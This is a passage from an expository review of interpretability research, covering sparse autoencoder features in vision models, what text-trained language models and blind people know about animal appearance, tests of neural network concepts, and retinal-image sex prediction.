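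In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a model to use the right region of a picture for each property, without human labels for the properties. A language model proposes properties such as "black beak", and CLIP identifies the patches of a picture that match them. Earlier models of this type often attended to unrelated regions, and by Saralajew and colleagues' account their scores kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value after the relevant region was deleted. Jeon and colleagues gave each property a typical patch to compare with the picture, and report better localisation at similar accuracy. Their method ties "black beak" to what CLIP associates with those words, so any errors in CLIP's associations carry over.

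Ramachandram instead used a little human help. His model collects information about twelve body parts separately, and a fixed table sets which part's information is used to score each property. The score for eye colour, for example, uses only the information collected under "eye". Without human marks showing where the parts were, the model's attention peaked on or next to the named part in just 8.0 per cent of cases. This rose to 52.8 per cent when people marked the parts in about 27 training pictures, and to 70.4 per cent when they marked all 5,394. Accuracy on species also rose slightly, from 86.4 to 88.9 per cent.

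A few marks produced a large improvement, but Ramachandram measured only where the attention pointed, not what happened when the part was hidden. His model reads patches that a large vision transformer has already processed, and by then each patch can contain information from the whole picture. The patch over the eye may also contain information about the beak and the branch the bird is sitting on. Blurring only the eye would show how much the model's answer depends on the eye itself.

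## Features extracted from a network without human labels

A probe or a bottleneck model can find only properties that somebody has already labelled. If a network recognises cats partly by a pattern that has no name, nobody will collect examples of it, so neither method will reveal it. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a network's activations without labelled examples, and people name the features afterwards.

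### Rewriting activations as a short sum

For each set of activations x in one layer, the autoencoder gives every feature i on its long list a value fᵢ, which is zero for most features, and rebuilds x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a fixed starting point and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. In the standard version, which Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, each fᵢ is a weighted sum of the activations with negative results set to zero. Training adjusts the weights, the directions and b to minimise

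‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the values at zero, and λ sets its strength. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values.

In an invented example, a layer has two units, b = (1, 1) and three features: fur, with direction (1, 0); eyes, with direction (0, 1); and cat faces, which have both, with direction (0.6, 0.8). An image patch produces the activations (4, 5). With λ = 1, three possible descriptions compare as follows.

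| Description of (4, 5) | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| b + 3 fur + 4 eyes | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| b + 5 cat face | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| b + 4 eyes | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The first two descriptions are equally accurate, and the penalty favours the shorter one. This is sensible if the network has a feature for cat faces. But the autoencoder would produce the same description if the later layers used fur and eyes separately, because its training does not depend on what the later layers do.

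The penalty also removes weak features. If the activations were (4, 1.2), leaving out the eyes would add only 0.04 to the error, while including them would add 0.2 to the penalty. A pattern that barely changes the activations may therefore have no feature of its own, even if the network relies on it.

Theory gives some reason to expect the method to recover real features. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) assume that a picture arises from a few hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant, out of a very large number of possible ones. Under certain conditions, a network trained to classify such pictures must represent these variables as a weighted sum. Its activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball should then be close to the sum of its activations for each alone, which was roughly true in the vision transformer they tested.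 If only a few variables are present at a time, a sparse method can in principle recover them from the sum. The argument also requires every variable to matter for the classification task, so it covers fur only if the labels depend on fur.

### How the features get their names

After training, a feature has a number and a direction but no name. Researchers usually name it as they name single units, from the pictures or patches that activate it most. In the usual automated version, a language model writes a description from such examples. A model then predicts from the description alone which new examples will activate the feature, and more accurate predictions give the feature a higher score.

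Both procedures can only produce names that people or language models already have, and human categories often influence the features before they are named. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) chose the strength of the sparsity penalty by inspecting the features it produced. Klindt and colleagues recommend judging extracted features by how interpretable they are, because nobody knows the true ones. In one such test, people see several words that strongly activate a feature and one that does not, and try to pick the odd one out. In a study Klindt and colleagues cite, people succeeded 57 per cent of the time with ordinary word vectors and 71 per cent with sparse versions. This is good evidence that sparse features are easier to understand. But if researchers keep the settings that yield understandable features, we should expect the features they publish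 to resemble human concepts.

Some researchers replace the human judges with another network. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a separate image encoder to score whether a feature has a single meaning, and finds more such features when the list of features is longer. The results were very similar whether the separate encoder was CLIP or DINOv2. They still depend on what image encoders represent as similar, which did not agree well with people's judgments of colours.

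The reliability of a feature's name also depends on the examples used to choose it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the pictures that activate a feature most explain it only if the feature responds to something at the place where it is active. Pictures that differ in a single property would test a name more strictly. The SUB collection has such pictures of birds, but its makers designed it for concept bottleneck models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that no comparable test exists for sparse autoencoders on complex pictures.

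### Parts, edges and lighting in DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a vision model. It examines DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of pictures without labels or captions. Training rewarded the model for describing different crops of a picture consistently and for filling in hidden patches. Any human categories in its features must therefore come from the pictures or from the people who later interpret the features.

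DINOv2 divides a picture into 256 patches and represents each as a vector of 768 numbers. It also produces five vectors that do not correspond to any patch, four of which are called registers. Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on the vectors from 1.4 million ImageNet pictures, allowing only eight features to be active for each vector. The features accounted for just over 88 per cent of the variation in the vectors. If the remaining 12 per cent includes faint patterns that people cannot see, the autoencoder has no features for them.

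The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers on DINOv2's activations for different tasks. With a linear classifier it is easy to calculate how much each feature contributes to an answer. If w lists the classifier's weights for "cat", feature i adds

average of fᵢ × (dᵢ · w)

to the score. For naming objects, the most important features included whole objects and parts of objects, as people would expect. The 50 most important features for separating objects from their surroundings all followed edges, such as the outline of an animal's ears or a sea urchin's spines. For judging depth, three groups stood out, which responded to converging lines, to shadows and to changes in fine detail.

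Other features did not correspond to anything people would call a part. Hundreds were active only in the registers and responded to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting or wide-angle lens distortion. Three were active throughout the collection and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

Beattie and colleagues measured how well features from DINOv3, a later model from the same family, match body parts. They trained autoencoders on 56,300 pictures of fish and tested them on 4,600 others in which people had marked ten body parts. For each part, they picked the feature that predicted it best and ranked all image patches by the strength of that feature. A score of 1 means that every patch showing the part ranks above all the others, while a useless feature scores about the share of patches that show the part. The average score was 0.54,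 and seven of the ten parts had a feature that scored at least 0.3. Their examples include features that match the eye, the head and the dorsal fin.

Luck will account for some of the matches between the autoencoder's 16,384 features and human labels, but not most of them. On a collection of everyday scenes, the best autoencoder had a feature scoring at least 0.3 for 57.6 per cent of the labelled categories. A simpler method that sorted patches into 16,384 clusters reached that score for 2.6 per cent, although high scores are also harder to reach with yes-or-no clusters. Among fish parts, those that cover few patches had lower scores, so a poor match for a small part may mean only that the autoencoder had too few examples.

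These figures also depend on human labels. They measure how well the best feature for "eye" fits the patches people marked, but not what the thousands of other features respond to. Beattie and colleagues came closer to answering that question with *Heliconius* butterflies, some of which mimic one another so well that only subtle marks distinguish them. They ranked features by how well each separated two mimics, and an expert co-author examined the top five for each of three pairs. Between 60 and 100 per cent matched marks that biologists already use. The rest could be unrecorded marks, accidents of photography or mixtures, and we can't tell which by comparing them with known marks.

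### Features active everywhere except on the animal

Fel and colleagues found what they call "Elsewhere" features. For a wide range of ImageNet categories, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the most important features for naming the animal was active on the grass, the sky and everything else in the picture except the animal. The feature is active only in pictures that contain the animal, so it is not simply a background detector.

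The researchers tested what these features depend on by covering random parts of a picture, using 8,000 runs for each explanation. For each spot, they averaged the feature's activation over the versions in which that spot stayed visible. The activation depended most on the animal. A feature can activate at a patch of grass because of a rabbit several patches away, since a transformer passes information between patches. Covering the rabbit creates an unnatural picture, but that alone would not explain why the animal mattered more than the rest of the scene.

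An "Elsewhere" feature is useful because the classifier averages each feature over all patches. Suppose a rabbit covers 16 of the 256 patches. A rabbit-fur feature with the value 1 on those patches and 0 on the rest averages 16/256, or about 0.06. An "Elsewhere" feature with the value 1 on the other 240 patches averages about 0.94, so with equal weight it contributes fifteen times as much to the score for "rabbit". If tall grass then hides half the rabbit, the average for the fur feature halves, while that of the "Elsewhere" feature rises slightly, as long as the visible half is enough to activate it. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence this way makes recognition more robust when part of an animal is hidden.

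The feature is active on patches that show no rabbit, in pictures that contain one, and people would not list this among the signs of a rabbit. A person who saw only the active patches would probably name the feature "grass", and a score for overlap with labelled pixels, like the one Bau and colleagues used for single units, would support that name. Yet the feature separates pictures with rabbits from pictures without them much as people do. Whether it matches a human concept therefore depends on whether it is used to sort patches or whole pictures.

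### General features that fall silent

Researchers choose how many features the list contains, and their choice changes what they find. A single feature in a short list can split into two or more in a longer one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this in Gemma, a language model, using features for the first letter of a word. The researchers detected splitting by letting a probe use one feature and then two. The second feature made the probe much more accurate for words beginning with L but made little difference for N.

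Absorption, the other problem in the study's title, is harder to notice. A general feature stops responding in certain cases because a more specific feature responds instead. Suppose that in pictures fur has the direction (1, 0) and whatever is distinctive about cats adds (0, 1). A patch of dog fur then has the activations (1, 0), and a patch of cat fur has (1, 1). An autoencoder with room for two features can reconstruct both patches perfectly in either of two ways. It can have a fur feature that responds to both patches and a cat feature that responds only to the cat, or it can have a fur feature that responds only to the dog and a cat feature, with direction (1, 1), that includes the cat's fur.

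| Features in the list | Active on the dog | Active on the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Fur (1, 0) and cat marks (0, 1) | Fur | Fur and cat marks |
| Fur (1, 0) and furry cat (1, 1) | Fur | Furry cat only |

The second list uses fewer active features, so training tends to produce it. Researchers would then find a "fur" feature that responds to dogs and bears but not to cats. They might conclude that the network's concept of fur excludes cats, although its activations represent fur in the same way for all three animals. Silencing the feature would also mislead them, because the network's judgments about cats would not change. In the Gemma study, longer and sparser lists had more absorption, so making the list more detailed can make its general features less reliable.

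One remedy for feature absorption and splitting is a Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls. It reconstructs the activations several times, first using only the first few features and then using progressively more. The early features must therefore be useful on their own, which favours general ones such as fur. In an artificial test in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard autoencoder's general features stopped activating whenever a specific one was active, but the Matryoshka version's did not. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these autoencoders also had much less absorption and splitting than other designs on a language model, but did not eliminate either.

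*HiPACE* (2026) points out that the theoretical argument for this remedy holds only if the first feature lines up with the general property. The example with cats and dogs shows why it might not. If half of the furry patches show cats, the single direction that best reconstructs all of them lies about 32 degrees away from fur, towards cats. If only a tenth show cats, the angle is about 6 degrees. The feature's meaning would depend on the share of cats the researchers happened to include.

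Absorption might also explain the "Elsewhere" features. Suppose DINOv2's description of every patch, including those on the rabbit, carries the information that the picture contains a rabbit. A feature for a rabbit's ear can convey that information too, so on the ear the autoencoder can leave the general rabbit feature inactive and use another feature as one of the eight it allows. The general feature would then appear to exclude the animal, although DINOv2 makes no such exclusion. Fel and colleagues instead attribute the exclusion to DINOv2, as a kind of fuzzy spatial logic. Measuring how far the activations on the rabbit's own patches extend along the general feature's direction would help decide between the two explanations. Under either, the surrounding patches contain evidence about the animal that the classifier can use.

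### Different random seeds and untrained networks

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, a language model, and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. With 131,000 features per autoencoder, only about 30 per cent were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those trained with a penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a full list of the features the model uses.

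Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar one in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. Groups of unstable features also covered the same region of the activations in each run but divided it differently, like two maps of the same area drawn with different axes. The researchers then pooled distinct features from several runs to build more stable autoencoders that explained as much of the variation.

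This makes instability less worrying for common, influential features, which presumably include fur in a model of animals. It is a greater problem when searching for unknown patterns, because a rare pattern that appears in only one run could be a discovery or an accident.

Vision models have the same difficulty. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that small changes in the training pictures can greatly alter the features that ordinary autoencoders learn. It addresses this by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of activations from real pictures. Fel and colleagues used this version for DINOv2, so their features should be more reproducible than most. But a constraint can make runs agree by ruling out alternatives, so agreement does not establish that the network uses the remaining features.

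Untrained networks raise a more basic doubt. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic scores cannot tell features extracted from a trained language model from those extracted from one with random weights. This can happen because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. If a certain word always produces a similar pattern of activations, an autoencoder can find that pattern and a language model can name it. Similarly, the untrained network in de Vries and colleagues' colour experiment already had faint borders between colours.

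A feature's clear name and high score may reflect regularities in the data that almost any processing would preserve, so they are not evidence that training gave the network a concept. The evidence about DINOv2 is stronger on what the features do, since classifiers for different tasks used different features. Applying the same analysis to an untrained copy would show how much of this pattern comes from training.

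### Directions or regions

Fel and colleagues also came to doubt that activations are sums of a few nearly independent directions. In DINOv2, many directions were more alike than random ones would be. Some pairs were almost exactly opposite, such as the directions for white shirts and black shirts. The three position features that were active throughout the collection are also hard to reconcile with the idea that each feature is rarely active.

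"Into the Rabbit Hull" proposes that the activations for each image patch are a sum of several mixtures. One mixture might place the patch close to "rabbit" among animals, another close to "brown" among colours, and a third close to "fluffy" among textures. The weights within each mixture add up to 1, as in 0.7 fluffy and 0.3 smooth. A transformer is well suited to producing such sums because each attention head (a part that passes information between patches) computes a weighted average, and the layer adds the averages together.

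On this view, a texture such as fluffiness is a region around a typical example, and a patch can be nearer to that example or further away. This resembles the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's account of human concepts, such as colour categories, as convex regions, and it accommodates borderline cases such as plush toys. If this view is right, an autoencoder can misrepresent these regions because it represents features as directions. Fel and colleagues report that mixtures of only ten landmarks per picture reconstructed the activations about as well as the autoencoder did. They describe their evidence as compatible with the proposal, not as proof, and fluffiness is an illustration rather than a feature they measured.

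### The same features in different models

If separately trained models yield the same features, those features are less likely to be accidents of one network. To look for shared features, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (*Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) trained one autoencoder on three vision transformers. At each step, it turned one model's activations into feature values and had to reconstruct the activations of all three models from those values. The models were DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match pictures with captions) and a standard classifier trained on ImageNet labels.

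The resulting list of 6,144 features includes colours, thin wiry objects, bolts, open animal jaws and the faces of animals in a group. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models. Features can be active equally often but on different patches, so the researchers also counted how often a feature active in one model was active on the same patch in the other two. Finally, they compared the shared list with lists from autoencoders trained on each model separately.

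| Model | Active on the same patch in all three models | Shared features also found separately |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 26.6% | 26% |
| SigLIP | 34.4% | 23% |
| Classifier | 32.6% | 38% |

Among the hundred or so most important features, agreement on patches rose to between 50 and 80 per cent. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal. Part of that link comes from their measure of importance, which uses a feature's average activation. Frequently active features have both a higher average and more chances to coincide with activations in the other models.

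They interpret the low figures in the last column as a sign that joint training finds features that separate training misses. But Paulo and Belrose found that even two autoencoders trained on the same model may share only about 30 per cent of their features. Paulo and Belrose used a different model and settings, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the random seed could account for much of the mismatch. Joint training also rewards features that help reconstruct all three models, which makes the models look more alike than separate lists of features would.

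A feature that the three models share can still differ between them in what activates it. One shared feature responds to brown grass in photographs. When the researchers generated pictures to activate it as strongly as possible, the pictures for some of the models also contained birds. Geirhos and colleagues showed with single units that such pictures can mislead. Still, the birds suggest that the models agree on ordinary photographs partly because grass and birds appear together in them.

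Features shared between models are only weak evidence that people use the same features. All three models are transformers that divide pictures into patches, and the shared autoencoder was trained only on ImageNet photographs. Two of the models also learned from human labels or captions, so their human-like features may simply come from those. DINOv2 was trained without either, so its agreement with the others is better evidence that a feature comes from the pictures themselves. But adversarial pictures that mislead many networks show that models can also share patterns that people do not use.

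One feature on the shared list responds to dogs' faces in all three models but not to the eyes, which people count as part of the face. The eyes may only have a separate feature, in which case the gap is a product of the autoencoder. Agreement among the models does not show whether this is the case. By contrast, some features active only in DINOv2 respond to lines converging towards a vanishing point, a cue people also use to judge depth. On this point, the model that differs from the other two may be the closest to human vision.

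## What language models know about fur and eyes

A model trained only on text has never processed a picture of an animal. Engineers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of writing. Its only cues for fur are other words, such as "shed", "stroke" and "matted", and how often they occur with "cat" or "trout". People read and talk about fur too, but they don't count which words occur together.

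People blind from birth are a better comparison for this kind of learning than sighted people, who have seen the animals they read about. Blind people can stroke a cat, but most have never touched a hippo, so they learn about its appearance largely through language.

### Animals that blind people have never seen

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Each participant sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers recorded how often participants put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated these figures between the two groups and between individuals and groups.

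| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

On average, blind and sighted participants agreed well on shape and texture, though blind individuals varied a good deal. In another task, participants chose whether an animal has skin, scales, feathers or fur. Almost everyone chose feathers for pigeons, but 30 per cent of the blind participants chose fur for elephants, 45 per cent for rhinos and 50 per cent for hippos. Over 95 per cent of the sighted participants chose skin for these animals.

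Blind and sighted participants agreed most about shape and least about colour, even though colour was by far the easiest to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles with a few words that nearly all of them used, whereas their labels for shapes were long and varied. If blind people mainly remembered what others had told them, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour.

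Kim and colleagues propose that blind people infer an animal's appearance from its kind. For example, someone might reason that a hippo probably has fur because it is a land mammal and most land mammals have fur. This reasoning works badly for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. But it can be more accurate than sight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55 per cent of blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with 20 per cent of sighted participants.

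The proposal also fits a task in which kind and shape conflicted. When participants were asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot and 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe. But the colour result has other possible explanations, such as sighted people mentioning animals' colours less often or in unhelpful ways. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn animals' typical colours.

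A blind person who believes that hippos are furry can still know what fur feels like and that it keeps an animal warm. It would be odd to say that this person lacks the concept of fur because of a mistake about hippos. The same goes for a language model that is wrong about one animal. People can also state a fact correctly without using it. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in a study by Connolly and colleagues accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them.

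### Rating words by sense

Psychologists have collected ratings of how strongly people associate thousands of words with each sense, and researchers can ask a language model for the same ratings. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this for about 4,442 words and 18 kinds of rating in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Six kinds concerned senses, including touch and vision, and five concerned actions with a part of the body. The other seven, such as how exciting or how easy to imagine a thing is, did not concern a particular sense or movement.

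The researchers tested two models trained on text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and two trained on text and images, GPT-4 and Gemini. For each kind of rating, they checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of rating | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
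| Actions | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six successes in the last two rows. Xu and colleagues describe a decline in performance from the first kind of rating to sensory ratings and then to action ratings. The pattern was less regular when they compared how the ratings arrange words relative to one another, for example by placing "pasta" nearer to "noodles" than to "roses". The OpenAI models were only slightly worse on the senses and much worse on actions, while the Google models were about equally bad at both.

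Training on images seems to help. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-3.5's ratings for vision correlated with people's at 0.27, and GPT-4's at 0.76. GPT-4 tended to improve more on ratings that people's answers link more closely to vision, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 18 kinds of rating. This relationship weakened when the researchers used a less visual rating as the reference point. The 2025 version also finds that models trained on images come closer to people on related ratings such as touch. This matters for fur because people can often see that something is soft.

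However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of images. OpenAI disclosed little about how the two models differed, and GPT-4 may also have been better at following the rating instructions. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a study in which further training on a subset of the human ratings improved models considerably. Some of the gap may therefore come from how a model converts what it has learned into a rating, although such training could also teach it the raters' habits.

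The ratings cover only a small part of a concept. They record how much people experience fur by touching it, but not what it feels like. A model could give the right number without linking fur to softness, or know that fur is soft and still give the wrong number. A more open task is to list a concept's properties. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) gave 21 models two such tasks that psychologists had given to people and found a large, consistent gap between models and people. It tested abstract concepts, though, and models may do better with fur.

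### Dimensions from the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, an observer sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The task does not tell the observer what to compare, so the choices reveal which properties the observer finds important. To recover these properties, researchers describe each object by a list of weights on unnamed dimensions. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, and the probability that an observer pairs objects i and j, leaving out k, is

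P(i and j) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

A program adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It allows no negative weights and favours lists with few weights above zero. An invented example has two dimensions, "animal" and "furry", and three objects, a cat, a trout and a fur hat.

| Observer | Cat | Trout | Fur hat | Most likely pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
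| Goes mainly by kind | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | Cat and trout, 94% |
| Goes mainly by surface | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | Cat and hat, 94% |

With real data, the program has to find the weights from the choices alone. People then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights, much as they name the features of a sparse autoencoder.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to people and to the image classifier VGG-16. The human data were 4.7 million judgements of pictures of 1,854 objects. For the network, the researchers took 20 million sets of three pictures and counted the two with the most similar activations in a late layer as the pair. They obtained 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

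The network's dimensions included roundness, greenness, softness and food. Human and network similarities correlated at 0.55 overall, and the best-matching single dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. But two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged most human dimensions to be about meaning and more of the network's to be about visual appearance or a mixture of the two.

One pair of well-matched dimensions, one from humans and one from the network, seemed to represent animals. To see where the two differed, the researchers looked for pictures with a high weight on one and a low weight on the other. The human dimension still picked out animals, including some that the network's dimension missed. The network's dimension also responded strongly to cages, mesh and natural objects that were not animals. It may respond to fine repeated lines, which both mesh and fur have,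 or to cages because photographs often show animals in them. Another dimension, apparently for string, also covered objects that were not string-like.

Saliency maps and visualisations had not exposed these differences, as both had seemed to fit the names. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered for each choice. They found that people and the network often made the same choice using different dimensions, as would be expected on ordinary inputs if the network used a stand-in for the concept.

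Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that image networks represent animals and food well by human standards, but not royal or sports-related objects, so animals should have been a favourable case. A network's training pictures and training objective affected its agreement with people much more than its size and architecture, which had essentially no effect.

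Language could supply some of the meaning that image classifiers lack. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about objects from language models and from models that also process images. From these judgements they extracted 66 dimensions that people could interpret. The models' representations of the objects also corresponded to patterns of activity in several regions of the human brain, including ones that respond to bodies, places and faces. They conclude that the representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

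The result is stronger than a list of plausible names because the brain activity is independent evidence. But the animal dimension in VGG-16 also had a plausible name and a good correlation. To test a dimension called "furry" in a language model, researchers would need to do the same search for objects that the dimension scores differently than people do.

### Repeating descriptions or forming a concept

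A sceptic can accept this agreement and still deny that a language model has the concept of fur, because the model may only be repeating what people wrote about furry cats. Beckmann and Queloz describe an extreme form of this view, on which a model does little more than tally which words follow a phrase like "The best pet is a". *Language writ large* gives a subtler version, on which language models completely lack the sensory and motor abilities that connect words to things, and some of the apparent depth of their answers may come from constraints inherent in human language at a large scale.

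*Symbols and grounding in large language models* replies that informed people still disagree about how much such a connection matters even for human meanings. It proposes looking for measurable differences between systems with and without the connection. If there are none, there is little reason to think the connection matters here.

The most useful test cases are questions whose answers people have not written down. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked how many colours objects were likely to have, using 30 pairs of similarly shaped objects, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Having many colours serves a purpose for one object in each pair but not for the other. Few texts count the colours in a manual, so an observer has to infer the answer from other information.

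The researchers tested 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. All of them gave more colours to objects for which colour is useful. The first column below gives the average correlation between individual people and a group or GPT-4. The second column compares group averages for the difference between the two objects in each pair.

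| Compared | All 60 objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two sighted groups | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Hauptman and colleagues infer from the second column that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colours from language in partly different ways. The gap between 0.60 and 0.23 may be partly due to chance, since there were only 30 pairs. It is also unclear how much GPT-4 relied on language alone, since Xu and colleagues count it among the models trained on images.

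The participants also explained their answers. One blind person reasoned that a manual needs one colour so that people can find it among other booklets. GPT-4's explanation began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". A sighted writer would use that phrase, but GPT-4 had not seen manuals in that way. Its explanation supports the sceptic, but the estimates are harder to attribute to repetition.

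Beckmann and Queloz offer a different reply, based on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. After much more training, it abruptly starts to succeed on new examples, and by some measures it becomes simpler inside at the same time. It is not obvious why a system that only tallied examples would do this. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that training can produce something beyond surface statistics, but grokking does not show that a language model has formed a general concept of fur.

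A question about an invented animal would test a model's concept of fur better than a question about hippos. The model's training text may have said that hippos are nearly hairless, so a correct answer could be pure recall. The blind participants' mistakes about hippos are in one respect better evidence of a concept, because they followed from a general belief about mammals. If a researcher describes an unknown animal that suckles its young and lives in snow, a model with the concept should predict that the animal has fur and would get cold if shaved.

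### Four tests derived from Fodor

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that concepts apply to things in the world, can be shared by different people, combine into larger concepts and thoughts, and act as causes in the mind. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned these conditions into four tests and applied them to five image networks, three of them already trained on photographs.

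The pictures showed small figures that differed in layout, shape and edge. Each of 18 invented words stood for one combination of these features. "Dax", for example, meant ovals with clean edges in a horizontal layout. Probes decoded the words and their component features from the networks' activations.

| Test | What the network has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Change its answer when the relevant property of the picture changes | About 98% correct |
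| Token of type | Represent "vertical" in the same way for ovals and rectangles | About 75% correct or better |
| Modular | Keep "oval" intact when researchers remove "horizontal" | Mostly passed |
| Causal | Lose the ability to tell layouts apart when researchers remove layout | Failed by all five |

When colour was paired with the right word in 99 per cent of training pictures, the pretrained networks' accuracy fell to about 75 per cent on pictures that broke this link. In the second result, a probe trained on "vertical" with a single combination of shape and edge did worse on new combinations than a probe trained on many combinations.

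After the researchers removed layout from the activations, a probe could hardly detect it, yet the networks' answers still distinguished layouts far better than chance. One explanation is that the network also represents "dax" as a whole and uses that to choose the word, without using the parts. Another is that the removal was incomplete. The method deletes directions along which a simple classifier can separate the layouts, and Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that a different method might change the result.

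Most of the evidence about language models bears only on the grounded test. Ratings, odd-one-out choices and colour estimates show whether a model's answers vary as people's do. Even this evidence is indirect for a model trained on text, because a change in an animal affects the model only if somebody writes about it. Mahner and colleagues' animal dimension does badly on the token-of-type test, because it misses some animals and responds to mesh.

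Beckmann and Queloz recount two findings about a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it, which supports the token-of-type condition. Amplifying the feature made the model bring up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions, which supports a causal role. Neither finding shows what the model loses without the feature.

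To run all four tests on fur, researchers would need to find a feature that responds to "pelt", "furry" and "thick coat", remove it, and check that the model still classifies the animal as a four-legged mammal but no longer predicts that it sheds. The last check is more complicated for fur than for the invented shapes, because a model may infer fur from an animal's kind, as blind people seem to. Its later layers could then infer from "mammal" that the animal has fur, even after researchers had removed the feature. The model would fail the causal test because it had linked fur to other concepts, even though having the concept partly consists of making such links.

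## Predictive patterns in eye scans and chess that experts had missed

People have a word for fur, so researchers know what to look for when they search a network for it. But in medical images and chess, networks have succeeded by using patterns that no expert had described. People may be able to learn such a pattern once somebody points it out. In other cases, researchers may know only how accurate the predictions based on a pattern are, and some patterns merely reflect how the data was collected.

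### Sex from a photograph of the retina

A photograph taken through the pupil shows the retina, its blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (the spot that gives the sharpest vision). Ophthalmologists have examined retinas since the mid-1800s without knowing that a retina could reveal a person's sex.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on retinal photographs of 284,335 patients to predict age, blood pressure, smoking and sex, among other things. The photographs came from UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. On new patients from each source, the area under the curve (AUC) for sex was 0.97, which means that, given the retinas of a random man and a random woman,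 the network would pick out the man 97 per cent of the time. The AUC for smoking was only 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A quirk of the data is a less likely explanation for the high score because it appeared in both groups, which differed in country, ethnic mix and cameras. Recognising the source of a photograph would not have raised the score, since the researchers calculated the AUC separately for each source. But the networks had trained on both sources, so these scores don't measure how well they would do on an unfamiliar one.

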